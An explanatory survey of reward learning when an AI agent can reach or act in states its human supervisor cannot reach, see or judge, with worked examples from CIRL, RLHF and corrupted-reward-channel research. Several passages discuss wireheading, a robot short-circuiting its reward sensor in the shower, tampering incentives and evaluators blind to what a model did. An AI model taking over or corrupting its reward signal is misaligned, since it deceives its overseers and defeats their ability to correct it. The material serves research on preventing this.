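# Reward learning when the agent can do things its supervisor cannot do or see

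## Reward learning and what feedback can cover

In reward learning, a machine learning system infers what people want from evidence they give, instead of pursuing a goal that a programmer has specified. The evidence may be a person's behaviour, a choice between two things the system did, or a score out of ten. People use this approach because many goals are hard to write as a formula. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. No one has a clear way to compute success at either task from a robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula that roughly captures the task often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what the person wanted.

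People can give evidence only about what they have done, seen or understood. A machine that can do other things, or act out of their sight, will reach outcomes for which it has no such evidence, and its behaviour in those cases depends on the assumptions it started with.

### States, actions and rewards

At each moment, a household robot's flat is in some *state*, which includes where the robot stands, which cups are dirty and whether the owner is at home. The robot takes an *action*, such as lifting a cup, and the flat moves to another state. Chance affects the result, so a full description includes *transition probabilities*, the chances of each next state given the present state and the actions taken. Lifting the cup might succeed 98 times in 100 and break it the other two. The *reward* is a number for each state that measures how good it is by the owner's standards, and the *return* is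 the sum of the rewards over a whole course of events. (Many models use a discount factor to give later rewards less weight.) A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. A state is *reachable* for the robot if some sequence of its actions can lead there from the start. The owner has different strength and tools, and so may be able to reach a different set of states.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the programmer supplies the reward, and the machine uses trial and error to find a policy that collects a lot of it. In reward learning, only the supervisor, here the owner, knows the true reward. *Regret* is the return of the best possible policy minus the return of the machine's policy, both measured in true reward.

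Most of the cases come from three research programmes. The oldest is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell set out the problem of inferring a reward function from the behaviour of someone who acts optimally.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two flaws in using inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to make robots helpful. The first, which is easy to fix, is that a robot that copies its owner's reward function after watching them get coffee will try to get coffee for itself. The second is that IRL assumes the person is acting alone, whereas a person who wants help would rather teach the robot. The paper proposes a game, CIRL, in which the human and robot both receive the human's reward but only the human knows the reward function.

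Their small example shows how beliefs turn into actions. A human makes two items: two staples, two paperclips, or one of each. The robot then makes 90 of one item or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1 and unknown to the robot. Suppose the human makes two staples if θ is below a third, one of each if θ is in the middle third, and two paperclips otherwise. Under the robot's *prior*, its beliefs before any feedback, every θ is equally likely. After it sees the human make two staples, its *posterior*, or updated beliefs, is spread evenly over the values below a third. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot acting alone from then on does best, in expectation, by treating the mean of its beliefs about θ as the true value. The mean here is one sixth, so the robot makes 90 staples.

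The robot can still make a suboptimal choice this way. If θ is 0.35, the human makes one of each, so the robot estimates θ as 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50 in total. Making 90 staples would have been worth 58.5, so the regret is 8.5.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the most widely used approach today. In Christiano and colleagues' version, three processes run in parallel. A policy acts and is trained to score well on a reward model, people say which they prefer of two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and the reward model, a neural network, learns to predict those preferences. People gave feedback on less than one per cent of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the reward model generalised to the rest. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual form for language models now, in which people compare two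 answers to the same prompt and a penalty keeps the policy from drifting too far from its starting model.

### What each kind of feedback reveals

Feedback comes in three main kinds. In a *demonstration* the supervisor does the task. In a *comparison* the supervisor looks at two outcomes and picks one. In a *direct rating* the supervisor gives one outcome a score. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that a single model can cover a great deal of this. Each piece of feedback is a choice from a set of options, and the person chooses well but not perfectly. The probability of choosing option *c* from a set *C* is

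$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

where *r* is the reward and β says how reliable the person is. The literature calls such a person Boltzmann-rational; "noisily rational" is plainer. With two options only the difference in reward matters. If β is 1 and the two are equally good, the person picks each half the time. If one is better by 1 the person picks it 73 per cent of the time, and if it is better by 3, about 95 per cent. Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other.

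The owner's errors are useful because they help a learner work out how much better one option is than another. If the owner always picked the better option, the learner would find out only which one that was. Because mistakes grow rarer as the gap between the options widens, the learner can infer the size of the gap from how often mistakes occur. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that noisy comparisons of this kind leave less ambiguity about the reward than flawless ones. They also warn that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. Real people's errors do not follow that form. People go on making slips even when the difference is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues had to allow for a ten per cent chance that a rater answers at random.

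What a learner can infer from a person's choice depends on the options the person had. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to cross a room with a rug in it. A person compares two paths, one over the rug and one around it, and prefers the second. Both paths end at the goal, so the robot learns something about the rug but nothing about the goal. It learns more from a demonstration of the second path, because the demonstrator could have walked anywhere, including to places short of the goal, and chose not to. But the robot has to assume what the demonstrator could have done, and if that assumption is wrong, it will draw the wrong conclusion from the choice.

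For outcomes that get rated, a rating gives more information than a comparison, because it attaches a number to a single outcome. Skalse and colleagues consider the most generous case, in which the learner sees the exact total reward of every course of events possible from the starting state. Even these data don't constrain the reward of anything unreachable.

### Too little data and missing coverage

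Suppose the owner has a wooden salad bowl, and the robot can wash it, wipe it, or sand it down and oil it. The owner has compared washing with wiping ten times and chosen washing eight times. With only ten answers, the owner's actual preference for washing could be stronger or weaker than this. A thousand answers would give a close estimate of that preference, but no information about how the owner values sanding and oiling.

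Econometricians call these difficulties problems of statistical inference and problems of identification. Tjalling Koopmans, quoted in Manski's *Identification and statistical decision theory* (2024), separated the two in 1949 by proposing to imagine that the researcher already knows the whole probability distribution behind the data, and to ask what would still be unknown. A quantity is *identified* if unlimited feedback would determine it uniquely, and unidentified if two different values of it would produce the same feedback. Statistical problems shrink as observations accumulate, but Manski notes that more data of the same kind does not help with identification problems, which require a different kind of data or stronger assumptions.

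The feedback identifies the gap in value between washing and wiping, but not the value of sanding, because it has no *coverage* there, meaning it carries no information about that outcome. Similarly, in the paperclip game, a human whose θ is 0.35 and a human whose θ is 0.6 both make one of each every time, so the robot learns no more from watching a thousand rounds than from watching one.

This problem is extreme for demonstrations. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the standard example of a reward that is zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal and so fits any behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, also note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. To address this, they show, for one class of models, what a learner gains from watching the same person act under two different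 discount factors or in sufficiently different environments.

Where the feedback leaves a gap, the prior fills it. Say that two reward functions, $r_1$ and $r_2$, give the same probability to every piece of feedback the owner could supply. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each by the same factor, and the factor cancels:

$$\frac{P(r_1 \mid \text{feedback})}{P(r_2 \mid \text{feedback})} = \frac{P(r_1)}{P(r_2)}$$

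The odds between them stay exactly where they were before the owner said anything.

Many systems have no explicit prior but still face this problem. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) call the set of rewards that fit the feedback the feasible set, and observe that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from it and treat it as the true one. They propose choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss across the set. That loss also measures how poor the feedback is for a given purpose. If it is too large, the designer has to collect other feedback or accept a weaker guarantee.

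### When an open question matters

Plenty of what feedback leaves open is harmless. Comparisons fix only differences, so a learner cannot tell from them whether the washed bowl is worth 3 and the wiped one 0, or 103 and 100. But adding the same constant to the return of every course of events changes no decision. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, state the general result that, for evaluators who see everything, noisily rational comparisons determine returns up to a constant, which is enough to determine the best policy. It may still be impossible to learn the reward of each separate step. For example, two extra points for picking up a cup and two off for putting it down, however that happens, cancel by the end of the day and leave the total return unchanged.

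An unresolved difference in reward matters when the robot can choose between the two outcomes. Suppose wiping the bowl is worth 0 and washing it is worth 3, and the owner would either love a freshly sanded bowl (10) or mourn the old surface (−10). The owner's thousand answers about washing and wiping do not distinguish these two cases, so the robot's choice depends on its prior and how it handles uncertainty. A robot that maximises expected reward will sand the bowl if its prior gives more than a 65 per cent chance that the owner would love the result, and otherwise wash it. A robot that assumes the worst will always wash it, and will get 7 less reward than it could have if the owner would have loved the sanded bowl.

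Skalse and colleagues give a general test, under which ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the feedback leads to the same result in the intended use. Most of the feedback sources they study pass when the use is to find the best policy in the same environment, because the rewards of unreachable states are not needed. Ambiguity becomes a problem when feedback from one environment has to guide action in another, or when the agent can reach states that the person who supplied the feedback could not. If the reachable states are very different, they conclude that no guarantee is possible and that the learned reward depends mostly on the learner's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some explanations of the data to others.

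The owner's behaviour may not show how much an action is worth when a robot does it, if the action's transition probabilities are different for the robot. Suppose the owner carries a tray upstairs and spills it one time in ten, and the owner's behaviour shows that carrying the tray is worth 8 on average. A safe arrival might be worth 10 and a spill −10, or both might be worth 8 because the owner does not mind spills. Either way, the average is 8. A clumsier robot that spills every other tray would average 0 in the first case and 8 in the second, and it cannot tell which case it is in from behaviour that depends only on the owner's average.

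### Three ways in which coverage fails

Supervisors cannot demonstrate outcomes they are unable to bring about. The owner of the flat cannot lift the wardrobe, so no demonstration will include a clean floor behind it, and a learner would be wrong to infer that the owner prefers the dust. Comparisons can help here. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for tasks that people can recognise but not perform, and they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about an hour of human judgements. But the supervisor needs to see the outcome, or a good likeness of it, and some outcomes are too dangerous to try even once.

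Sometimes an outcome occurs but the supervisor cannot see it. A supervisor looking from the door, for example, cannot tell a clean room from one with the dust swept behind the wardrobe. Lang and colleagues give the example of people who rate a chatbot's answer without seeing the web pages the model read to produce it. The rating then reflects what the person believes happened. Their formal analysis shows that knowing exactly what the evaluator saw does not always remove the resulting ambiguity.

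Sometimes the supervisor sees everything the agent does but cannot judge it. An owner who knows nothing about wiring, for example, can watch a robot replace a wall socket without knowing whether it did the job correctly. Lack of time has much the same effect as lack of knowledge, and Lang and colleagues note that people need more and more time to check everything a language model did as its tasks grow more complex. Christiano and colleagues let raters mark two clips as impossible to compare, which removed the pair from the training data, but the reward model still gave both clips a score.

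Most supervisors who cannot see or properly judge a state rate it anyway. In one respect, this makes blindness and poor judgement more dangerous than lack of reach. If the owner has never visited a state, the data has a gap that a careful learner can at least notice. But a confident rating of the wall socket looks like any other rating, so a learner that takes it at face value has no sign that anything is missing.

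The cases cover these failures one by one, starting with a 2017 example with only two states, one of which the supervisor cannot reach.

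## Two states and a supervisor who cannot reach one of them

Soon after the CIRL game appeared in 2016, AI safety researchers disagreed about whether it protected an agent against wireheading, in which an agent takes over its own reward signal and feeds itself high rewards. Some argued that it did, because a CIRL agent uses its observations only as evidence about the supervisor's reward and so gains nothing by corrupting them. Others pointed out that the agent never sees the reward itself, only the actions the supervisor takes because of it, and thought that these actions could mislead the agent as badly as a faulty reward signal could. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* took up the question in 2017 with a two-state example, worked out by Tom Everitt and Victoria Krakovna, in which the agent ends up in the wrong state.

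### The example

Call the states $s_1$ and $s_2$. On each turn the agent picks one of three actions. Action $a_1$ takes it to $s_1$ and $a_2$ takes it to $s_2$, with certainty and whatever the supervisor does. The third action, $w$, lets the supervisor decide. The supervisor has two actions, $a^H_1$ and $a^H_2$, which are easier to follow under the names "leave" and "stay", after what they do in $s_2$. In $s_1$ they do nothing, and the agent remains in $s_1$ whichever one the supervisor picks. In $s_2$ their effect depends on chance and on a number $p$ that the agent does not know:

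| Supervisor's action in $s_2$ | Chance of moving to $s_1$ | Chance of remaining in $s_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| "leave" ($a^H_1$) | $1 - p$ | $p$ |
| "stay" ($a^H_2$) | $0.5 - p$ | $0.5 + p$ |

The supervisor prefers $s_1$. The agent sees the supervisor's actions correctly in $s_1$, but in $s_2$ its perception is faulty and it always sees "stay", even though the supervisor has chosen "leave". The agent knows neither the preference nor the fault. It considers two hypotheses:

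| | $p$ | Supervisor prefers | Perception in $s_2$ | Real action in $s_2$ | Action the agent sees | Chance of moving to $s_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 (true) | 0.5 | $s_1$ | faulty | "leave" | "stay" | 0.5 |
| H2 (false) | 0 | $s_2$ | sound | "stay" | "stay" | 0.5 |

The last two columns are the same in both rows. Under H1 the supervisor is trying to get out of $s_2$ and succeeds half the time. Under H2 the supervisor is trying to remain there and fails half the time. (The paper's text describes the move as going from $s_1$ to $s_2$, which must be a slip, since the supervisor is acting in $s_2$.)

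Suppose the agent thinks faults in its perception are rare and starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of H2. It hands over a million turns in $s_2$, sees "stay" every time and moves to $s_1$ on about half of them. Both hypotheses predict this, so the odds are still 99 to 1. The agent concludes that the supervisor prefers $s_2$ and from then on always chooses $a_2$. If $s_1$ is worth 1 per turn and $s_2$ is worth 0, the agent gets 0 on every turn when it could have had 1, and no policy could do worse. It cannot correct this mistake, because the supervisor's actions have no effect while it plays $a_2$, and handing over turns again would only produce more of the same observations.

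The agent can return to $s_1$ at any time and correctly see which action the supervisor takes there. But the supervisor's two actions in $s_1$ have the same result, so preferring one state to the other gives the supervisor no reason to choose one action over the other. The agent therefore learns nothing from the choice about which state is better. All its evidence on that question comes from $s_2$, where it misreads what it sees.

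The example therefore needs both faults. If the agent saw correctly in $s_2$, it would see the supervisor trying to leave and know which state the supervisor preferred. If one of the supervisor's actions in $s_1$ could lead to $s_2$, the agent would see the supervisor avoid that action.

### How delicate the construction is

The agent cannot detect its misreading because it does not know $p$. If it knew that $p$ was 0.5, it would know that "stay" never leads out of $s_2$. The first time it apparently saw "stay" and then found itself in $s_1$, it would realise that it had misread the action. In Everitt's earlier version of the example, in a forum post, the agent knew the transition probabilities. In the published version it does not, probably for this reason.

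Even if the agent doesn't know $p$, the fault stays hidden only when $p$ is exactly 0.5. The chances in the table stay between 0 and 1 only if $p$ lies between 0 and 0.5. A supervisor who is really trying to leave then succeeds at least half the time, and one who is really trying to stay ends up in $s_1$ at most half the time, so the two ranges meet only at one half. If the true $p$ were 0.4, the agent would move to $s_1$ after 60 per cent of the apparent "stay" actions. No value of $p$ allows that, and the agent would eventually have to conclude that its perception was faulty. The longer version of *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) concedes more generally, in a footnote, that misleading a CIRL agent requires a much more involved construction than misleading an ordinary reinforcement learner, so CIRL agents may be less vulnerable.

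The claim that $s_1$ gives no evidence also assumes that the supervisor chooses actions only for their effects. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the best pair of policies in a CIRL game as the pair that human and robot would follow if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned the reward function. They could agree in advance that "leave", when chosen in $s_1$, means "I prefer $s_1$". The action has no other use there and the agent sees it correctly, so one turn would tell the agent which state the supervisor prefers. The example therefore counts against an agent whose supervisor has agreed no such code, but not against an ideal pair of CIRL players. The case without a code is more realistic, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a real implementation has to deal with coordination problems.

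### Missing coverage on its own

An agent can go wrong even without the misreading. A simpler example has two states, home and away. Home is worth 0 per step, and away is worth +1 with prior probability $q$ and −10 otherwise. The supervisor knows the value of away but can act only at home. The agent sees all of the supervisor's actions correctly, and it can go to either state and stay there.

The agent only observes the supervisor choosing between things at home, such as opening the window or leaving it shut. Under the noisily rational model, the probability of each choice depends on the rewards of the available options and the supervisor's reliability, not on the reward of being away. Any record of choices is therefore equally likely whether being away is worth +1 or −10. As with sanding the salad bowl, $q$ stays at its prior value, however long the record is and however many mistakes the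 supervisor makes.

An agent that maximises expected reward compares home, at 0, with the average value of being away:

$$q \cdot 1 + (1-q)\cdot(-10) = 11q - 10$$

This is above zero when $q$ exceeds 10/11, or about 0.909. Two agents with slightly different priors can watch the same supervisor for years and then do opposite things:

| Prior $q$ | Average value of being away | What the agent does | Regret per step if things turn out badly |
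|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | −0.10 | stays home | 1, if away is worth +1 |
| 0.92 | +0.12 | goes away | 10, if away is worth −10 |

Judged by its own prior, each agent gains only about a tenth of a point from its choice. But if supervisors of this kind in fact split evenly between loving and hating the away state, an agent with a prior of 0.92 loses an average of 4.5 points per step and never finds out that its prior is wrong.

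It never finds out because going away brings no feedback either. Suppose instead that a single step away revealed its reward, and that the agent had 100 steps to spend. It could try one step, remain for all 100 if the reward was +1, and go home after losing 10 if it was not. The trial pays on average if $100q - 10(1-q)$ is above zero, which means a $q$ above 1/11. The missing feedback raises the confidence that the agent needs before it goes from 9 per cent to 91 per cent. (The trial also depends on being able to come back. If the away state were a trap, seeing its reward on arrival would be no help.)

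Inference can continue without the missing evidence, but the prior that the evidence would have updated stays unchanged. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, writes that there is "no Bayesian free lunch", although a Bayesian analysis of a model with unidentified quantities is always possible given a proper prior on everything unknown.

Such a belief can easily pass for something the agent has learned. A statistics blog post, *How to think about “identifiability” in Bayesian inference?* (2014), gives the example of an unknown number between 0 and 1 whose prior is a smooth hump centred on one half. The data carry no information about the number, so the posterior is the same hump, which is still a well-behaved distribution. Likewise, an agent with $q$ at 0.92 after a year at home reports that probability in the same format as the ones it did learn. A designer would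 have to compare it with the starting value to see that it had not changed.

One response is to stop relying on a single prior. The econometrics paper *Estimation Under Ambiguity* argues that a badly chosen prior is more worrying when the data identify a quantity only partly, because the prior's influence does not fade as observations accumulate. It takes a class of priors close to a preferred one and looks for the decision with the best worst-case result across that class. With a preferred $q$ of 0.92 and a margin of 0.02 either way, the worst prior is 0.90 and the agent stays home. With a margin of 0.01, the worst prior is 0.91, the average value of being away is just above zero, and the agent goes. This is more cautious than trusting 0.92, but the designer has to choose the margin, and the feedback at home does not help with that choice.

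### Linked rewards

So far the agent's beliefs about home and away have been independent, but they need not be. Suppose the designer thinks half of all supervisors like open windows, and that 95 per cent of those supervisors would also like the away state, compared with 85 per cent of the rest. Overall, $q$ is still 0.90, and the agent starts out staying home.

If the supervisor opens the windows day after day, the agent becomes almost certain that the supervisor likes them open, $q$ rises towards 0.95, and the agent goes away. If the windows stay shut, $q$ falls towards 0.85 and the agent stays at home. The supervisor still gives no feedback about being away. The agent learns the supervisor's taste in windows and uses the designer's two percentages to form a belief about the away state.

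A second designer might assign the 95 per cent to people who keep their windows shut. The second designer's agent would then go away exactly when the first designer's agent stays home. Both sets of assumptions give the same probability to every record the supervisor could produce at home, so no such record could show which designer was right. Further observations would not raise $q$ above 0.95 either, because that number is part of the prior.

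At the extreme, a designer could assume that everyone who likes open windows likes being away and that no one else does. Enough feedback about windows would then completely determine the reward of the away state. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) shows formally that, in some models, a prior can make a parameter identified in the Bayesian sense even though the data alone could not identify it.

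Designers need not avoid such links, since no agent could generalise without them and many are sensible. In the paperclip game, the link is a reward formula that uses the same θ for small and large batches. It lets the robot learn something useful even though the human never demonstrates anything on the robot's scale. But a human with room for only ten paperclips would make the same choices between two items as one with more room, so a robot that relied on the formula would overestimate the value of 90 paperclips. Using the same θ is reasonable for moderate amounts of office supplies, but the robot cannot tell from the human's choices where it stops being reasonable.

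### Would it help to give the agent fewer actions?

A commenter on Everitt's forum post attributed part of the problem to the difference between the actions available to the agent and those available to the supervisor. The supervisor cannot move from $s_1$ to $s_2$, so it cannot provide information about the difference in reward, but the agent can easily make the move. If the agent could not, the commenter wrote, its beliefs about $s_2$ would not matter. The commenter then asked what would happen if the agent could take only the actions available to the supervisor.

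Everitt called it a good question but did not think the agent needed to be able to move to $s_2$, since it could end up there by chance. In his view, the essential features were that the agent could force a stay in $s_2$ and that the human's action in $s_1$ revealed nothing about $s_2$.

In the home and away example, the commenter's restriction works as long as the agent starts at home and nothing else can move it. Its belief about the away state then can't affect what it does, so an agent with a prior of 0.92 behaves just like one with a prior of 0.90. But both stay home even if away is worth +1, and so forgo 1 on every step. A later method similarly restricts the agent to actions an advisor might take.

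In the original example, the restriction would have another effect that neither of them mentioned. Suppose it limits the agent to "leave" and "stay", with the same chances of success as the supervisor, and the agent is in $s_2$. The agent believes that the supervisor prefers $s_2$, so it tries to remain there by choosing "stay". This should fail half the time under H2, but it never fails under H1, which is the true hypothesis. Ten successes in a row favour H1 by 1,024 to 1, enough to overturn the initial odds of 99 to 1 against it. The agent can then infer that its perception in $s_2$ is faulty and that the supervisor was trying to leave. The original agent never runs this test because $a_2$ always keeps it in $s_2$ under either hypothesis.

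Everitt's point about chance holds in the simpler example. Suppose the agent cannot leave home by itself, but an accident carries it away on one step in a hundred, after which it can stay away or return. Suppose also that being away is really worth −10 per step. Over 1,000 steps, an agent with a prior of 0.90 is carried away about ten times, goes straight home each time and loses about 100 in all. For an agent with a prior of 0.92, being unable to leave by itself only delays the loss. The first accident comes after about 100 steps, and the agent then stays away for the other 900 or so, losing about 9,000.

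The argument still holds if the agent cannot force a stay in the away state but can lengthen its visits, say from two steps on average to ten. Its belief about that state would still affect how much reward it lost. The belief becomes harmless only when none of the agent's actions changes how much time it spends there. The agent may still end up away and lose reward, but no other available policy would have done better, so its regret is zero.

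The condition about the supervisor's action at home is harder to drop. Suppose the supervisor has two actions at home that are equally good except that one is safe and the other has a 50 per cent chance of leading to a single step away. If being away is worth +1, a noisily rational supervisor with β equal to 1 takes the risky action about 62 per cent of the time. If being away is worth −10, the supervisor takes it less than 1 per cent of the time. A single refusal of the risky action lowers $q$ from 0.92 to about 0.81, which is enough to keep the agent home.

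With a risk of one in a hundred, the two kinds of supervisor are much harder to tell apart, because they take the risky action about 50.3 and 47.5 per cent of the time. An agent that starts at 0.92 needs between four and five thousand observations, on average, before the odds reach 100 to 1 against going away. This is slow but possible, whereas no number of observations would be enough if there were no risk at all. Another way to remove the condition is to let the supervisor comment at home on places they cannot go, which is the idea behind decoupled feedback.

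### A supervisor who makes the mistake instead

Another commenter objected to the example's use of a misread action. If the human acts in perfect accordance with their preferences, and the agent correctly observes and learns from this, the agent will arrive at the right values. Everitt's example drops the assumption of correct observation, but the commenter thought it better to drop the assumption that the human acts perfectly. One suggestion was an automated system that takes the human's place in $s_2$ and always picks the same action. A programmer could easily make this mistake, and the agent has no basic understanding of the difference between a human and an imperfect machine.

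Everitt agreed that a human who acts irrationally in some state, for example because of drugs or propaganda, could be modelled similarly. He preferred the sensory error because it doesn't require the human to be irrational, and because he was interested in the agent wireheading itself rather than the human being wireheaded. He also thought such errors were plausible, since small, deliberately chosen changes to an input can make a neural network misclassify it.

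The commenter's version is more robust than the published one because it doesn't need the coincidence at one half. In it, the supervisor prefers $s_1$ but, under some influence in $s_2$, always chooses "stay". The agent correctly sees "stay". Moves to $s_1$ then occur exactly as often as that action produces them, whatever $p$ is, so even an agent that knew $p$ perfectly would notice nothing odd. The agent that uncovered the misreading by trying "stay" itself would gain nothing here, because it was never wrong about which action the supervisor took.

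*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) shows that a general preference for simple explanations does not tell an agent what a person wants either. Its learner explains behaviour by splitting it into a reward function and a planner, the process that turns what a person wants into what the person does. Many different splits fit the same behaviour. The simplest include degenerate ones, and the splits that people would find reasonable are complex. The learner therefore needs what the paper calls normative assumptions about the reward or the planner, and it cannot deduce these assumptions from observation. For the supervisor in $s_2$, one such assumption might be that choices made under the influence of a drug do not count as evidence of what the person wants.

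## Judging a state without being in it

A supervisor who can't leave home may still know how good or bad it is to be away, and be able to say so. In the home and away example, watching the supervisor open windows, even for years, would not change the agent's probability that away is good, but the supervisor's verdict on the away state can. Suppose the supervisor gives one verdict, and such verdicts are right four times in five. An agent with a prior of 0.92 that away is good hears "bad", lowers its probability to about 0.74 and stays home. An agent with a prior of 0.90 hears "good", raises its probability to about 0.97 and leaves.

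*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* calls feedback *decoupled* when the agent receives a report on one state while in another. The paper proposes decoupled feedback as a remedy for faulty sensors, but it can also provide evidence about states that the supervisor cannot reach.

### Which states can report on which

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* gives the example of a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot learns a state's reward only while it is in that state, so every reading about the shower comes from the broken sensor. Suspecting a fault hardly helps, because the false reading might be the one for baking cakes instead. The paper proves that if any pattern of corruption is possible, every policy's worst-case regret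 is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each world with another that produces the same readings but has good and bad states swapped. A policy cannot tell the two worlds apart, so whatever it gains in one it loses in the other.

With decoupled feedback, an agent in state $s$ receives the name of a randomly drawn state $s'$ and a reading of the reward of $s'$. The reading is blank if $s'$ cannot be judged from $s$.

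A graph can represent the possibilities, with a dot for each state and an arrow from $s$ to $s'$ if an agent in $s$ can get a reading of $s'$. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each state has a single arrow, to itself. In CIRL, arrows run from each state to those that the supervisor's actions could soon bring about, since the supervisor's choice of action shows which result is better. In the two-state example with the misread action, the only informative arrows start from the state where the agent misreads.

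An agent can also learn values from stories, such as news reports and novels. Wherever it can hear a story, it can learn about the value of any state that a story can describe. In one version of semi-supervised reinforcement learning, a person occasionally evaluates a situation carefully. If this happens while the agent is back in the lab, where engineers have made sure that its sensors work, the agent can learn about the value of every other state from there.

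### Learning by majority vote

The paper's smallest example has two states, each worth 0 or 1. The agent knows that its readings are corrupt in at most one of them, but not which. Pairs in the table give the reward of $s_1$ and then that of $s_2$:

| Feedback | Readings in $s_1$ | Readings in $s_2$ | True rewards still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (0, blank) | (blank, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |
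| Decoupled | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

With ordinary feedback, either reading could be false on its own, but with decoupled feedback, any answer other than (0, 1) would mean both states were corrupt, which the agent knows is impossible.

The agent is lucky that the readings agree. If it read (0, 1) in $s_1$ and (1, 0) in $s_2$, it would know that one of the two states was corrupt but not which one. A third state that reports on both would break the tie.

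Theorem 19 gives the general condition. Suppose that at most $k$ states are corrupt. The agent can learn the true reward of every state if, for each one, it can get a reading from a state known to be safe or readings from more than $2k$ different states. If $k$ is 3, seven states are enough, because at most three give a wrong reading and at least four give the right one, so a majority vote finds it. Repeated readings from the same state count as one vote, because the theorem treats corruption as a fixed property of the state.

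The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other, which rules out traps. Learning then takes a finite number of steps on average. The proof imagines an agent that wanders at random and shows that it needs at most

$$4D\,|A|^{2D}\,|S|^3$$

steps, where $|S|$ is the number of states, $|A|$ the number of actions, and $D$ a limit on the average time that a good route takes between any two states. With ten states, four actions and a $D$ of 5, this comes to about 21 billion. The bound is very loose, and a safe lab can make learning far quicker. If each turn in the lab brings a reading of one of 100 states at random, the agent will have heard about all of them after some 520 turns on average, without setting foot in the other 99.

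Under the same conditions, an agent that maximises expected true reward has *sublinear* regret (Theorem 20), meaning its average regret per step shrinks towards zero. For instance, if total regret grew as the square root of time, it would be 100 after 10,000 steps and 1,000 after a million, so the average would fall from 0.01 to 0.001.

The proof builds a simpler policy with sublinear regret, which explores until it knows all the rewards and then uses a standard algorithm to learn how its actions change the state. The Bayesian agent, by definition, minimises expected regret under its prior. If its regret kept growing in proportion to time in any world that the prior gives nonzero probability, its expected regret would eventually exceed the simpler policy's, contradicting that definition. The prior can slow the agent down, but it cannot cause a permanent split here like the one between the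 agents with priors of 0.90 and 0.92.

### Errors that follow the question

This requires most of the reporting states to be sound, unless a safe one is available. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* argues that this is a natural assumption for sensor faults. For example, water in the shower corrupts what the robot perceives there but not its readings in the kitchen. The paper concludes that ordinary reinforcement learning meets the condition only if nothing is corrupt, and that CIRL often has too few states reporting on each state. It argues that stories and evaluation in the lab can meet the condition under "reasonably realistic assumptions".

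Taking a vote across states does not correct a supervisor's own mistakes. The owner who knows nothing about wiring will misjudge the wall socket whether the robot asks in the kitchen, the hall or the lab, so answers collected in seven states would all contain the same error. The paper accepts that irrational supervisors and mistaken evaluations need other assumptions. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) likewise notes that an expert with bounded rationality can lead a learner to a corrupt reward function. Learning from stories has the same weakness if most of the stories share a bias.

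The agent can't discover $k$ from its readings either. A world with no corrupt states produces the same readings as one in which every state is corrupt in the same way. The designer has to supply $k$, or say which states are safe, as the designer of the home and away agent had to supply a prior. But an engineer can at least test the sensors in a lab, whereas nothing at home could test the figure of 0.92.

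Uesato, Kumar and colleagues later considered an agent that can influence all of its feedback mechanisms, so that no state is safe, in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020). They combined decoupled feedback with a supervisor's approval and showed that the resulting algorithms give the agent the right incentives for what they call a natural class of corruption functions. The result still depends on an assumption about how feedback goes wrong, though a weaker one than requiring a safe state.

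### Rating behaviour that never happened

The theorems take the reports as given. In practice, somebody has to show the supervisor a state that neither the supervisor nor the agent has visited. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) proposed doing this with a learned model of the environment, in a method called ReQueST, for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization".

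A program first acts at random in the environment, without a supervisor, and a model learns from the record to predict what follows each action. The program then uses the model to generate short hypothetical sequences of events. The supervisor labels each step good, neutral or unsafe, and four neural networks learn to predict the labels. This repeats until the supervisor is satisfied with the predictions. An agent acts for real only after that, using the model to plan and the average of the four networks' predictions to score its plans.

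The central step in the method is choosing what to ask the supervisor. Reddy and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a runaway train. One supervisor wants as few people as possible to be hit, while another would never divert the train towards anyone. The two agree whenever one of the tracks is empty or fewer people stand on the current track than on the other. If training contains only such scenes, the agent cannot tell from the labels which supervisor gave them. A single invented scene with five people ahead and one on the side track is enough to distinguish them, because only the first supervisor would divert the train.

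Ideally, the method would ask the question whose answer most improves the agent's later performance, but nobody can compute that for a realistic task. It instead uses four substitutes and asks one question of each kind per round, about the events where the four networks' predictions differ most, those with the highest predicted reward, those with the lowest, and those least like anything the supervisor has labelled.

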